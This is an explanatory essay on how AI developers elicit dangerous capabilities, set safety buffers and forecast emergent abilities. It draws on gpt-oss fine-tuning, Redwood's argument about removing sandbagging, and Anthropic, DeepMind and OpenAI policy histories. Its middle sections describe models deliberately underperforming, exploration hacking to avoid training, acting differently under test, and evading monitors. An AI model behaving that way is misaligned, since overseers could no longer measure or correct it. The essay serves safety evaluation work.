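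When fine-tuning uses a lot of compute, it becomes hard to tell whether it revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker who could spend a seven-figure dollar sum on compute. The original training took 2.1 million H100 chip-hours, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) put the price of an H100 at just under $4.50 an hour. At that price, $1 million would buy about a tenth of the original training compute, and $9.5 million would buy all of it.

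For misuse, it matters little whether fine-tuning revealed a hidden skill or taught a new one if an attacker could carry out the same training. For a model that might act dangerously on its own, counting a newly taught skill overstates the risk, because nobody will give the model that training in deployment. Testers can get some idea of whether the skill was hidden or taught by running the same fine-tuning on an older, weaker model. If that model improves just as much, the fine-tuning probably taught the skill.

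### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who was skilled in machine learning and could collect relevant data, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% with little or no loss of general ability. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking, using the reinforcement-learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

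The biology version improved substantially on many tests. On long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. Testing only the released model would have missed this improvement. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using a web browser, which suggests that much of the knowledge was available before the extra training.

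The model remained weak at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though some of its training was aimed at this. OpenAI reports that every model it tested scored below the median expert's 42% on published procedures. On a new set of 52 unpublished procedures, they all scored below 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Wallace and colleagues also had several copies of the model vote on answers to multiple-choice questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, but this did not raise the score.

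The hacking version barely improved. Its gain on professional-level exercises, which Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training, was within the margin of error, and it still scored 3 percentage points below o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. In five simulated networks, every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful runs and choosing among several next steps, but none of these methods added more than 4 points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would probably be practical only on a private copy of the target software.

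Fine-tuning had less to fix in hacking. The original model never refused these tasks. The browser was of little use, since the fine-tuned model did not try it in 74% of runs and what it found helped in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time, misusing tools and giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on this kind of work.

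OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field. High is the level at which OpenAI's framework requires stronger safeguards. The conclusion relies on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average. If OpenAI had underestimated o3's capability, it could have made the same mistake with gpt-oss.

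Wallace and colleagues also found that releasing gpt-oss would add little to what other open models could already do. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, an open model from China. The researchers did not give DeepSeek R1 or the other open models the same fine-tuning, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

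The hacking result is a less reliable upper bound on what attackers could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws. They also used basic tools and scaffolds, which is a serious gap because a better scaffold could help with several of the failures they describe, such as the model giving up too soon. Project Naptime's scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on some tasks, though it helped much less on others.

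Three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang) examined an early draft and unpublished details of the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked most urgent. In response, OpenAI added training data on laboratory errors, a new test, and stronger scaffolds. These changes make the study more credible but also suggest that the first version elicited less capability than it could have.

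### What $36 of computing can add

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker with little money and no outside help could improve a hacking agent. They limited themselves to eight hours of computing on one H100 chip, at a total cost of less than $36, and used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights. Before any improvement, the agent solved 58% of 36 exercises from a competition for high-school students, with one attempt at each. The best method raised this to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%.

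The best method at this budget was to have the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure. Simply repeating the attempt also helped a lot, but less. Both methods require starting again from the same state, which an attacker can do with a stolen file but not with a login page that locks after a few wrong passwords. An attacker with only one chance has to improve the agent beforehand, and eight hours of computing spent that way produced a much smaller gain.

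Wei and colleagues had an agent attempt 54 practice exercises, then fine-tuned it on its 33 successful runs. The resulting model consistently beat the original on separate test exercises. It had learned only from its own work and from knowing which attempts succeeded, so the training looks much more like bringing out a skill than teaching one. Longer training made the model's solutions more alike, so it gained less from repeated attempts. A tester who measured only single attempts could therefore choose a version that is less dangerous than others when an attacker can try many times.

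The $36 result seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, where a far more ambitious fine-tuning effort added almost nothing to the model's hacking ability. Part of the difference is that Wei and colleagues compared a single attempt with the best of several, while OpenAI gave its model 12 attempts per exercise both before and after fine-tuning, so its starting score already included the benefit of repeated attempts. The $36 study also used easier exercises, and its Qwen model had probably had less training as an agent. Fine-tuning adds most when the developer has done the least of this training already.

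The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the skill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that training small open models specifically to persuade people could make them as persuasive as larger, more expensive models. This training increased persuasiveness more than using a larger model did. Developers don't normally train models to be as persuasive as possible, so persuasion had more room to improve than hacking did in gpt-oss.

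### Does training remove underperformance?

A negative result after fine-tuning would be much more convincing if testers could show that the training had removed whatever was holding the model back. Redwood Research sets out the argument they would need. The testers train the model on one set of tasks and measure it on another, and the argument has three premises:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
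2. The training penalises underperformance, by giving it a lower reward or counting it as an error.
3. When training penalises underperformance, the model stops underperforming on the test tasks too.

#### Underperformance that never appears in training

Training can correct a model for holding back only if the model holds back during training. Redwood Research imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks, who trains the model on five chosen at random and tests it on the other five. The model might hold back on only one task, such as colluding with another model. There is an even chance that this task is in the test half, where training would not correct the problem. If two of the ten tasks involved collusion, both would still end up in the test half 22% of the time. The developer can safely assume that training covers the problem only when there are many tasks of every important kind, and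 dangerous tasks take a long time to build.

Testers may also choose training tasks that differ from the test, to avoid teaching the skill they want to measure. The more the two sets of tasks differ, the less likely training is to correct underperformance on the test. Training and test conditions can differ even when the tasks are the same, because demonstrations written by people differ from the text a model writes.

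Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject restored performance on others. However, their models held back on every subject, including whichever one was used for training. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about a model that holds back on just one task.

#### Skills that people cannot demonstrate or grade

Training can penalise underperformance only if there is a better answer to compare the model's answer with, or a grader who can tell that the model could have done better. Both become hard to find if the model is more skilled than the people training it. A model that copies human demonstrations perfectly will score as well as the demonstrators, and its training error will be low even if it could do much better. Greenblatt and colleagues produced a small-scale version of this problem by using Llama 7B's answers as demonstrations.

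Trainers who are less capable than a model can partly compensate by spending more time. Redwood Research points out that a person could spend a week writing or checking something that a model produces in five minutes. For a 40-hour week, that is 480 times as long. This may be enough when the model is only somewhat better than its trainers and extra time helps with the task.

The time a person needs for a task is a less useful guide to whether a model can do it when the model has different strengths. A model that has read much of the internet might recognise an anonymous writer by style, which a person would struggle to do in a week. The best approach for a model can also be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to work like the experts could have made them perform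 worse.

Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it still requires reliable grades. A program can grade hacking exercises, so testers can reward solutions they would never have thought of. In biology, grading a new laboratory plan reliably is slow, and an expert's opinion of the plan may be wrong. Training on questions with known answers is much easier, but it cannot reward a model for solving problems that experts have not solved. A negative result after fine-tuning is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill in biology than in hacking, and it is weakest for skills in which models may already exceed people.

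#### Penalties that do not work

Redwood Research thinks that an accurate penalty would usually change the model, because "do your best" is a simple rule that a few examples should be enough to teach, much as a few examples are enough to stop a model refusing. The fast recovery in the password experiments supports this. The penalty might not change the model if it is small, or if the model never produces the behaviour that would earn a reward.

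Fine-tuning penalizes rare underperformance only slightly. If a model deliberately fails one task in a thousand, correcting this would raise its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points. Training could easily leave that failure in place, even if the task is the one that would show whether the model is dangerous.

In reinforcement learning, a model might also deliberately avoid trying the approaches that work, so that training never rewards them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In the password experiments, training on mathematics also failed because it had no working approaches to reward, although the model wasn't avoiding them on purpose. Supervisors can tell the model which approach to try and check that it does so competently. They need to know a good approach to suggest, so this again works best for skills that people understand.

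Models might gain some skills outside training. For example, a future model might learn on the job for a month at a time, even though its developer had trained it only on tasks lasting a few days. The developer might then have no practical way to train the model on month-long tasks, and so no way to correct underperformance on them. Redwood Research also mentions the more speculative possibility that a very advanced model could interfere with its own training, but it worries mainly about ordinary failures such as too few examples and imperfect demonstrations.

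Developers can test the argument by building models that underperform in various ways and checking whether fine-tuning restores their performance, as Greenblatt and colleagues did. Success with several quite different kinds of model would be good evidence that the cause of the underperformance doesn't matter much. But experimenters can hide only skills they already know how to elicit, so these tests can't cover skills that no one has yet managed to elicit, where a negative result would be most misleading.

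### Evidence of deliberate underperformance

Some models can underperform on dangerous tasks when told to, and AISI confirmed this even for open models several generations behind the best. The evidence so far on whether models do this without being told is mostly reassuring. AISI used an automated monitor to search more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found none in which a model reasoned about deliberately underperforming. In a few cases, however, a model noticed it was being tested and acted differently.

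If we treat the transcripts as independent, finding no cases in 2,700 puts the average rate at or below about 0.11%, with 95% confidence. This limit applies only to cases the monitor would have caught. If it catches half of them, the limit on the overall rate doubles, and if a model can underperform without writing down any reasoning about it, the search can't measure how often that happens. The UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that its monitors may have missed some cases. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, and the search is worth repeating on newer ones because models are getting better at recognising tests.

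However, *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as showing that some models strategically underperformed without being told to. That study used situations designed to bring out scheming, whereas AISI searched the records of its ordinary tests, so the two findings could both be right. Together they suggest that some models can underperform without being told to, but seldom, if ever, did so in routine testing in 2025.

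AISI found that its monitors detected deliberate underperformance less accurately on a more complex task, possibly because they confused it with honest mistakes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) considers current models unlikely to escape basic monitoring, but notes growing concern about how fragile that monitoring is.

AISI also found underperformance harder to detect in models trained to underperform than in models told to do so. Fine-tuning could be especially useful for the trained models because it does not require testers to detect the underperformance first. The password-locked models were also trained to underperform, and fine-tuning on a handful of good demonstrations restored most of their performance on three of the four main tasks. Testers would need similar demonstrations of the dangerous skill they are testing for.

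## Early warning signs and safety buffers for the next model

A negative result applies only to the model tested, however thorough the elicitation. A developer that keeps training will soon have a stronger model, and it takes a risk even before releasing that model if someone could steal the weights or the model could act on its own. To justify further training, the developer needs some reason to expect a warning before a later model becomes dangerous.

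Companies look for this warning by testing for precursor capabilities, which are easier than the dangerous ones and which they expect to appear first. For example, a developer worried about models that automate AI research might test whether a model can do ordinary software engineering. The safety buffer is the gap between the capability level that triggers an alarm and the level the developer considers dangerous.

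Companies have usually measured this distance in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer doubles its training compute and also finds a method that gets the same performance from half as much compute, the new model has four times the effective compute of the old one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) treats a model as having *K* times the effective compute of a baseline if it performs as well on relevant tasks as the baseline would with *K* times the training compute.

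Effective compute is an average over many tasks, so a steady rise in it can hide a sudden gain in one skill. Anthropic planned to track effective compute on data related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. But it called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with another measure.

### The argument for continuing to scale

The argument assumes that a model cannot gain the dangerous capability without first gaining the precursor, and that testers can detect the precursor when it appears. It also assumes that the two are far enough apart for the developer to run at least one test in between. If these assumptions hold and the latest test found no precursor, the developer can train until the next test without reaching the dangerous level. Anthropic described its policy in these terms for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, promising tests at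 regular intervals as compute grows.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list further assumptions. The developer must anticipate the threats that the next models could pose and elicit the precursor properly. It must also track everything that raises capability, including data quality and architecture changes, and forecast the effects. They think developers could probably track these inputs, since developers control them, but they see no rigorous way at present to show that a precursor is necessary or that the gap is large enough.

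In their other paper, Barnett and Thiergart sketch three ways in which events could unfold:

- Adequate warning: the precursor appears, a test detects it, and the developer puts safeguards in place before the dangerous capability arrives.
- Tests too rare: the precursor does appear first, but the gap is smaller than expected and the model becomes dangerous before the next test.
- No warning period: the dangerous capability arrives together with the precursor or without it, so testing more often would not help.

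A single improvement could strengthen a precursor capability and the dangerous capability at the same time. For example, if a new training method made models much better at keeping track of long tasks, they might improve at software projects and network attacks in the same month. Barnett and Thiergart add that better elicitation can have the same effect, because a new scaffold may raise both scores together.

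#### The best case for buffers

Developers can test more often, but this leaves less effort for careful testing. Anthropic (2023) suggested that developers might need to test at every doubling of effective compute at higher levels of risk. A year later, it reported that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequency ahead of thoroughness and better methods.

A dangerous capability that appears without warning is harder to deal with, but this is less likely for some capabilities than for others. Even Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door. A model that cannot do the individual steps of a network attack cannot complete the whole attack by that route. These precursors are parts of the dangerous task, so a model needs them to do it.

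Even a skill that is necessary for an attack can give very little warning. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated network attack does, and a model has the same independent chance of completing each one. At 90% per step, the model completes the whole attack about 3% of the time, and at 98%, about 52% of the time. If a developer waited for 90% reliability on single steps before raising the alarm, an improvement of only eight percentage points would then take the model to succeeding about half the time. A threshold of 70%, where the whole attack almost never succeeds, would give a much earlier warning but would also trigger more alarms about models that are far from dangerous.

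A missed warning also matters less if the developer tests the finished model before releasing it. Barnett and Thiergart agree that thorough tests could detect a sudden new capability for misuse, and that the developer could then add safeguards or withhold the model. Testing before release doesn't help if an attacker steals the weights first, or if the danger comes from a misaligned model during training or internal use. Buffers are therefore most useful as a backup to these tests against misuse of a well-secured model. Developers have to rely on buffers much more when the concern is a model acting on its own, even though the case for buffers is weakest there.

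### How long a fourfold increase lasts

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test for the next level of dangerous capability after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, larger than the fourfold interval between tests, so that training could continue during testing.

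If a test showed warning signs and the next level of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume once it had the safeguards, or had concluded that the test was too sensitive and written a new one. If the model had already exceeded the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights and consider deleting them.

The worst case is a model that only just passes a test. Suppose the alarm goes off at 100 units of effective compute and the danger begins at 600. A model at 99 units passes, and the next test is due at 396. That leaves room for a further increase of about 1.5 times while the testers work. In general, the warning comes in time if

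*r* × *g*^*t* ≤ *b*,

where *r* is the increase between tests, *g* is the yearly growth in effective compute, *t* is the number of years that testing takes, and *b* is the buffer.

Anthropic estimated the growth rates in a footnote to its 2024 policy. The compute used to train frontier models grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year between roughly 2018 and May 2024. Better algorithms had the same effect as increasing compute by a further factor of 2.8 a year, and enhancements after training by another factor of 3. The combined factor is about 35 a year. If the yearly growth factor *g* is constant, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log *g* years.

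| Sources of growth included | Growth per year | Time for a fourfold increase | Time for a sixfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 times | 11.6 months | 15.0 months |
| Training compute and algorithms | 11.8 times | 6.7 months | 8.7 months |
| All of these and post-training enhancements | 35 times | 4.7 months | 6.0 months |

The first two rates come from research by Epoch AI, which put the growth of training compute at 4 to 5 times a year. At 5 times a year, a fourfold increase takes about 10 months. If better algorithms also triple effective compute each year, a fourfold increase in effective compute takes about 6 months.

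The rate for post-training enhancements is the least certain, since Anthropic called it an informal estimate, but changing it doesn't affect the result much. The fourfold interval would last 5.3 months if these enhancements gave a twofold gain each year, and 4.1 months if they gave a fivefold gain. A more important limitation is that all three rates are industry averages from before the first reasoning models. A single developer's models improve in jumps, and one jump can be larger than the interval.

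At the combined rate, the spare factor of 1.5 lasts about six weeks. Testing would have to fit into that time, and the target in the 2024 policy was to finish within about a month. The 2023 schedule was therefore consistent at average rates of progress, but it had little slack.

One new enhancement could use up that slack without retraining. Davidson and colleagues found that compute-equivalent gains of about 5 are common. A scaffold with a gain of 5 exceeds the fourfold interval between tests and leaves only a factor of 1.2 from a sixfold buffer. If it arrives when training has already advanced fourfold since the last test, the combined increase is 20 times, far beyond the buffer. This assumes that the gain applies to the dangerous capability and multiplies with the gain from training, which may not be true.

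Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if existing enhancements costing less than 1% of its training cost could take it to the dangerous level, and it told testers to use something close to the best elicitation available. These rules cover techniques the company already knows, but not those invented after the test. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training improved results on some science and mathematics tests as much as using roughly 10 times the training compute, a gain that would have exceeded the entire safety buffer.

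Nobody has good data on how quickly such enhancements accumulate. Eli and Joel, who studied the question for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, produced very rough estimates and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine and how they affect dangerous skills. The gap matters most when a model's weights are stolen or openly released, because other people can then keep enhancing the model outside the developer's control.

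### From fixed buffers to arguments

Anthropic found the sixfold buffer hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that in the first year, the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the buffer. The company relied on observation and rough predictions because its methods could not give confident ones. It judged the risk to be minimal while capabilities improved smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step prompting, which reduces the effective buffer. If better elicitation would have improved results as much as a threefold increase in compute, a nominal sixfold buffer is only twofold.

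The October 2024 policy no longer specified the size of the buffer because, Anthropic explained, the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine it. The policy also extended the three-month interval to six months and asked testers for informal forecasts of how much the results would improve before the next full assessment. At the combined growth rate in the same document, six months of progress equals about a 5.9-fold increase in effective compute, almost exactly the size of the previous buffer. The fourfold rule remained, so a model that improved unusually fast would trigger an earlier assessment, but at average rates the six-month limit would come first.

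In another respect, the 2024 policy was stricter. Anthropic now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. If a model was only just below a threshold, Anthropic could also allow less than a fourfold increase before the next assessment.

The same document gives an example of a precursor. To rule out the ability to automate AI research, Anthropic would test whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. A model that failed would count as below the threshold for AI research, while one that succeeded would need further tests. Under the 2023 policy, autonomous capabilities of roughly this kind were enough to trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic decided that this trigger was too low, which shows how much a developer's view of how close models are to being dangerous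 can change in a year.

By February 2026, Anthropic had dropped the fixed rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) mentions the fourfold interval and the sixfold buffer only in its record of earlier changes. Version 3.0 instead requires a Risk Report every three to six months, in which the company argues that its models' risks are acceptable. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a discussion of how that model changes the analysis. The idea of a precursor remains in a remark that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds.

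Anthropic also changed what it commits to do after a warning. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy and its successors up to version 2.2 committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Under version 3.0, Anthropic commits to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it has not matched them. Otherwise, a warning leads to analysis and publication but not necessarily to a pause.

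Anthropic's reason for dropping the buffer is that a pause by one careful company might let less careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument about competition, but it has no bearing on whether a warning would come in time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of 12 companies' policies, recommends that thresholds include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. It also found that several companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. Anthropic did publish its reasons, and it had the highest score in the review, though that score was only 34%.

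If AI begins to speed up AI research, a testing schedule set in months will allow more growth in effective compute between tests. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling of the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. At that pace, effective compute would grow about 1,225-fold a year, with a fourfold increase in a little over two months and a 35-fold increase in six. In November 2026, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5.2 had not reached this threshold, but in its stock-market filing it treated the threshold as met because of the progress it expected from future models. If that expectation is right, testing each new model will give much better protection than testing at fixed intervals.

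### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind adopted a similar policy in 2024, using the term Critical Capability Level for a level that requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its "early warning evaluations" often enough to get warning before a model reached such a level. In the first version of its framework, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. The sixfold interval was as large as Anthropic's whole buffer, so Google DeepMind needed a larger buffer for the same protection. It promised an "adequate" buffer but didn't specify its size.

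The company later called the warning score an alert threshold and defined it as the score at which a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. Because this definition ties the buffer to the test schedule, the company can lower the threshold or test more often if progress speeds up. That is more sensible than a fixed factor of six, but it requires forecasting progress over the next few months, and outsiders cannot check the buffer without seeing the forecast.

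Gemini 2.5 Pro set off such an alert in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote in its technical report that the model had passed the alert threshold for the first critical level in cybersecurity but had not reached the level itself. The company thought a revised model might reach it within the next few months. It responded by testing cyber capabilities more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

The alert did what a precursor test should do by warning the company not to assume that the next model would also be below the critical level. A plain negative result would have shown only that this model was below it. The company responded by preparing rather than pausing, which was reasonable as long as the safeguards were ready before a model reached the critical level.

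Google DeepMind has since added a formal step between ordinary models and critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which require a proportionate assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant. Intermediate steps like these give the company an option between doing nothing and applying its strictest measures, so it can set an earlier warning threshold.

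### Claude Opus 4 and the threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model passed the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for earlier models, and it had not established that Opus 4 passed the threshold. The safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

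The warning came in time in the sense that mattered most to users, because Anthropic had safeguards ready to apply, which it had been preparing since its first policy 20 months earlier. The deciding factor was the rule that a model counts as having passed a threshold if the company cannot show that it is safely below. The measured buffer did not produce this result, since Anthropic had abandoned the number seven months before. A developer without such a rule could have reported from the same evidence that nobody had demonstrated a dangerous capability.

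Anthropic also narrowed the required protection as the threshold came near. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May, in the same month as the decision. According to the policy's change log, that version no longer required the ASL-3 security measures to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by such insiders would add little to the risk from weapons, which depends more on many users finding a way past the safeguards. That may be correct, but a commitment provides less assurance if the developer can narrow it just before it applies.

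Anthropic's later assessment is mixed. Anthropic (2026) considers the safeguards a success because its policy pushed it to build them and they proved feasible. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but this largely failed because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous can make only a weak case to others.

### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

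OpenAI's framework has two upper levels for cyber capabilities, High and Critical. In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, a first for one of its launches, and described this as a precaution in the system card. In June, it found that GPT-5.6 did not reach Critical. On 7 August, as Reuters reported, it said it could not rule out Critical for the unreleased Astra model, and at the start of September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

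If High is the warning for Critical, OpenAI had about seven months' notice. At Anthropic's combined growth rate, effective compute increases eightfold in seven months, slightly more than the old sixfold buffer. This comparison is rough because the rate is an industry average from an earlier period and OpenAI may have applied High before any model had clearly reached it. The last negative result for Critical came only about two months before OpenAI could no longer rule out that level for its next flagship.

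The August warning came early enough to change how OpenAI released the model. OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. But the warning came later than it should have for development. Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, which implies that some work had been going on under weaker ones. OpenAI's controls are supposed to cover further development as well as release, so the warning should ideally have come before anyone was using a model that might be Critical.

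This case comes closest to Barnett and Thiergart's scenario in which tests are too rare. The lower level appeared first, and OpenAI noticed it. But the result went from negative to positive within one generation of models, so the decisive evidence had to come from tests of the finished model.

### Tests that no longer rule anything out

An early warning test is useful only while some models fail it. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to begin with simple tests, such as multiple-choice questions, and to run harder ones only if a model did well. By February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could no longer use those tests to make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high either, because answering biology questions is much easier than making a weapon.

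In this zone of ambiguity, as Anthropic calls it, the precursor test always gives a warning, so it no longer indicates how far away the danger is. Longer studies could help, but they are slow. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, found the results ambiguous, and noted that more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. At the combined growth rate, effective compute would increase roughly tenfold during a trial that takes eight months from start to publication. That is well beyond the old buffer, so even a clear result would provide little evidence about the newest model.

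When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. But it also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic also said that its November finding on the harder threshold, doubling AI progress, was uncertain for Mythos 5.2. Its finding on novel biological weapons relied on the judgement of expert graders.

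Anthropic has changed its thresholds, which makes successive findings harder to compare. It revised the definition of its AI research threshold in April 2026 and of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4.

Anthropic has responded by relying less on evidence that its models lack dangerous capabilities. Since Opus 4.5, it has committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model, whether or not it believes the model has crossed the threshold. Each report identifies how a misaligned model could do harm and explains what would prevent it, which is the argument Anthropic would need if its negative finding were wrong. This takes more work than a capability test, but it does not depend on the test providing early warning, which it may no longer be able to do.

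## Forecasting dangerous capabilities from trends

To choose a sensible safety buffer, a developer needs to know roughly how much better its next model will be. Developers usually estimate this by plotting the scores of past models against their training compute or release dates and extending the line. How useful this is as a warning of a dangerous capability depends largely on whether such capabilities grow steadily or appear all at once.

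### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted some capabilities. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Scores on tests of such an ability stay near the level of random guessing as training compute grows, then rise steeply. GPT-3's arithmetic scores, for example, stayed close to zero over several tenfold increases in compute, then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 operations.

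One of their examples is GPT-3's failure on the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one solved example. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with about eight times the training compute and without the changes they had suggested. The finding about GPT-3 was correct, but the explanation would have led people to expect larger models of the same kind to fail too.

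Elicitation methods can also start working suddenly as models get larger. Step-by-step prompting began to outperform ordinary prompting only at around 10^23 training operations. A tester who tried it on a small model, saw no benefit and stopped using it could have underestimated what the next, larger model could do.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. As with the 32-step network attack, a model that must get all ten independent steps of a task right passes with probability *p*^10, where *p* is its success rate per step.

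| Success rate per step | Chance of passing the ten-step task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 80% | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.60 |
| 99% | 0.90 |

A model's success rate per step can improve smoothly while its score for the whole task stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate this effect. A model that succeeds at each step 50% of the time passes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts, so a tester who runs 100 attempts has about a 91% chance of seeing no success.

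Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on arithmetic problems with GPT-3 models. When they counted the errors in each answer instead of requiring a perfect one, the same answers improved steadily with model size. When they still required perfect answers but used more test problems, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing measures.

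This should not reassure an evaluator concerned with whether a model can complete a whole task. An intruder who completes nine of ten steps has not reached the database, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A jump in that score means more danger to victims, even if the model improved gradually.

Smooth progress on the steps of a task helps a forecaster who measures the steps and knows how they combine. But the steps are rarely independent, which is why Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is only an approximation. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps in 90% of runs, its success rate on the whole task can be anywhere from 0 to 90%, depending on how the failures are distributed. It is 90% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0 if every run contains exactly one failure. The calculation is even harder for a model that can notice and repair its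 mistakes.

Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Wei, Tay and colleagues had already pointed out that some emergent abilities appear on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to get wrong. Snell and colleagues later found jumps on two multiple-choice benchmarks even when they scored the probability the model gave to the correct answer, which can change gradually. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, still describes such abilities as difficult to foresee by extrapolating from smaller models. Counting partial progress over many attempts will reveal some capabilities early, but forecasters can't rely on it to reveal all of them.

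### Predicting a capability that no model yet shows

If every existing model scores at the level of guessing, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information about future models in this situation. They fine-tuned weak models on the task. Scores were still flat across the weakest models and then rose, but the rise began at a weaker model than it did without fine-tuning. With more fine-tuning examples, it began at a still weaker model.

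They measured a model's general strength by its pretraining loss, which is lower when the model is better at predicting text. Their formula for the score on a task is

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*,

where *L* is the model's loss, *E* is the loss at which the score starts to rise, *B* is the score from guessing and *A* is the steepness of the rise. The starting point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, *D*:

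*E* = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*.

Snell and colleagues estimated the constants from many fine-tuning runs. They then reduced *D* to the few examples that fit in a prompt and calculated the point at which an ordinary prompted model should begin to succeed.

As a hypothetical example, suppose models fine-tuned on 8,000 examples start to succeed at a loss of 2.2, those fine-tuned on 1,000 at 2.1, and those fine-tuned on 125 at 2.0. Each eightfold cut in examples lowers this threshold by 0.1. Prompting with 5 examples, a further 25-fold cut, should lower it by about another 0.15, to 1.85. If the developer's best model has a loss of 1.95, it will fail when prompted, but a successor with a loss of 1.85 should begin to succeed.

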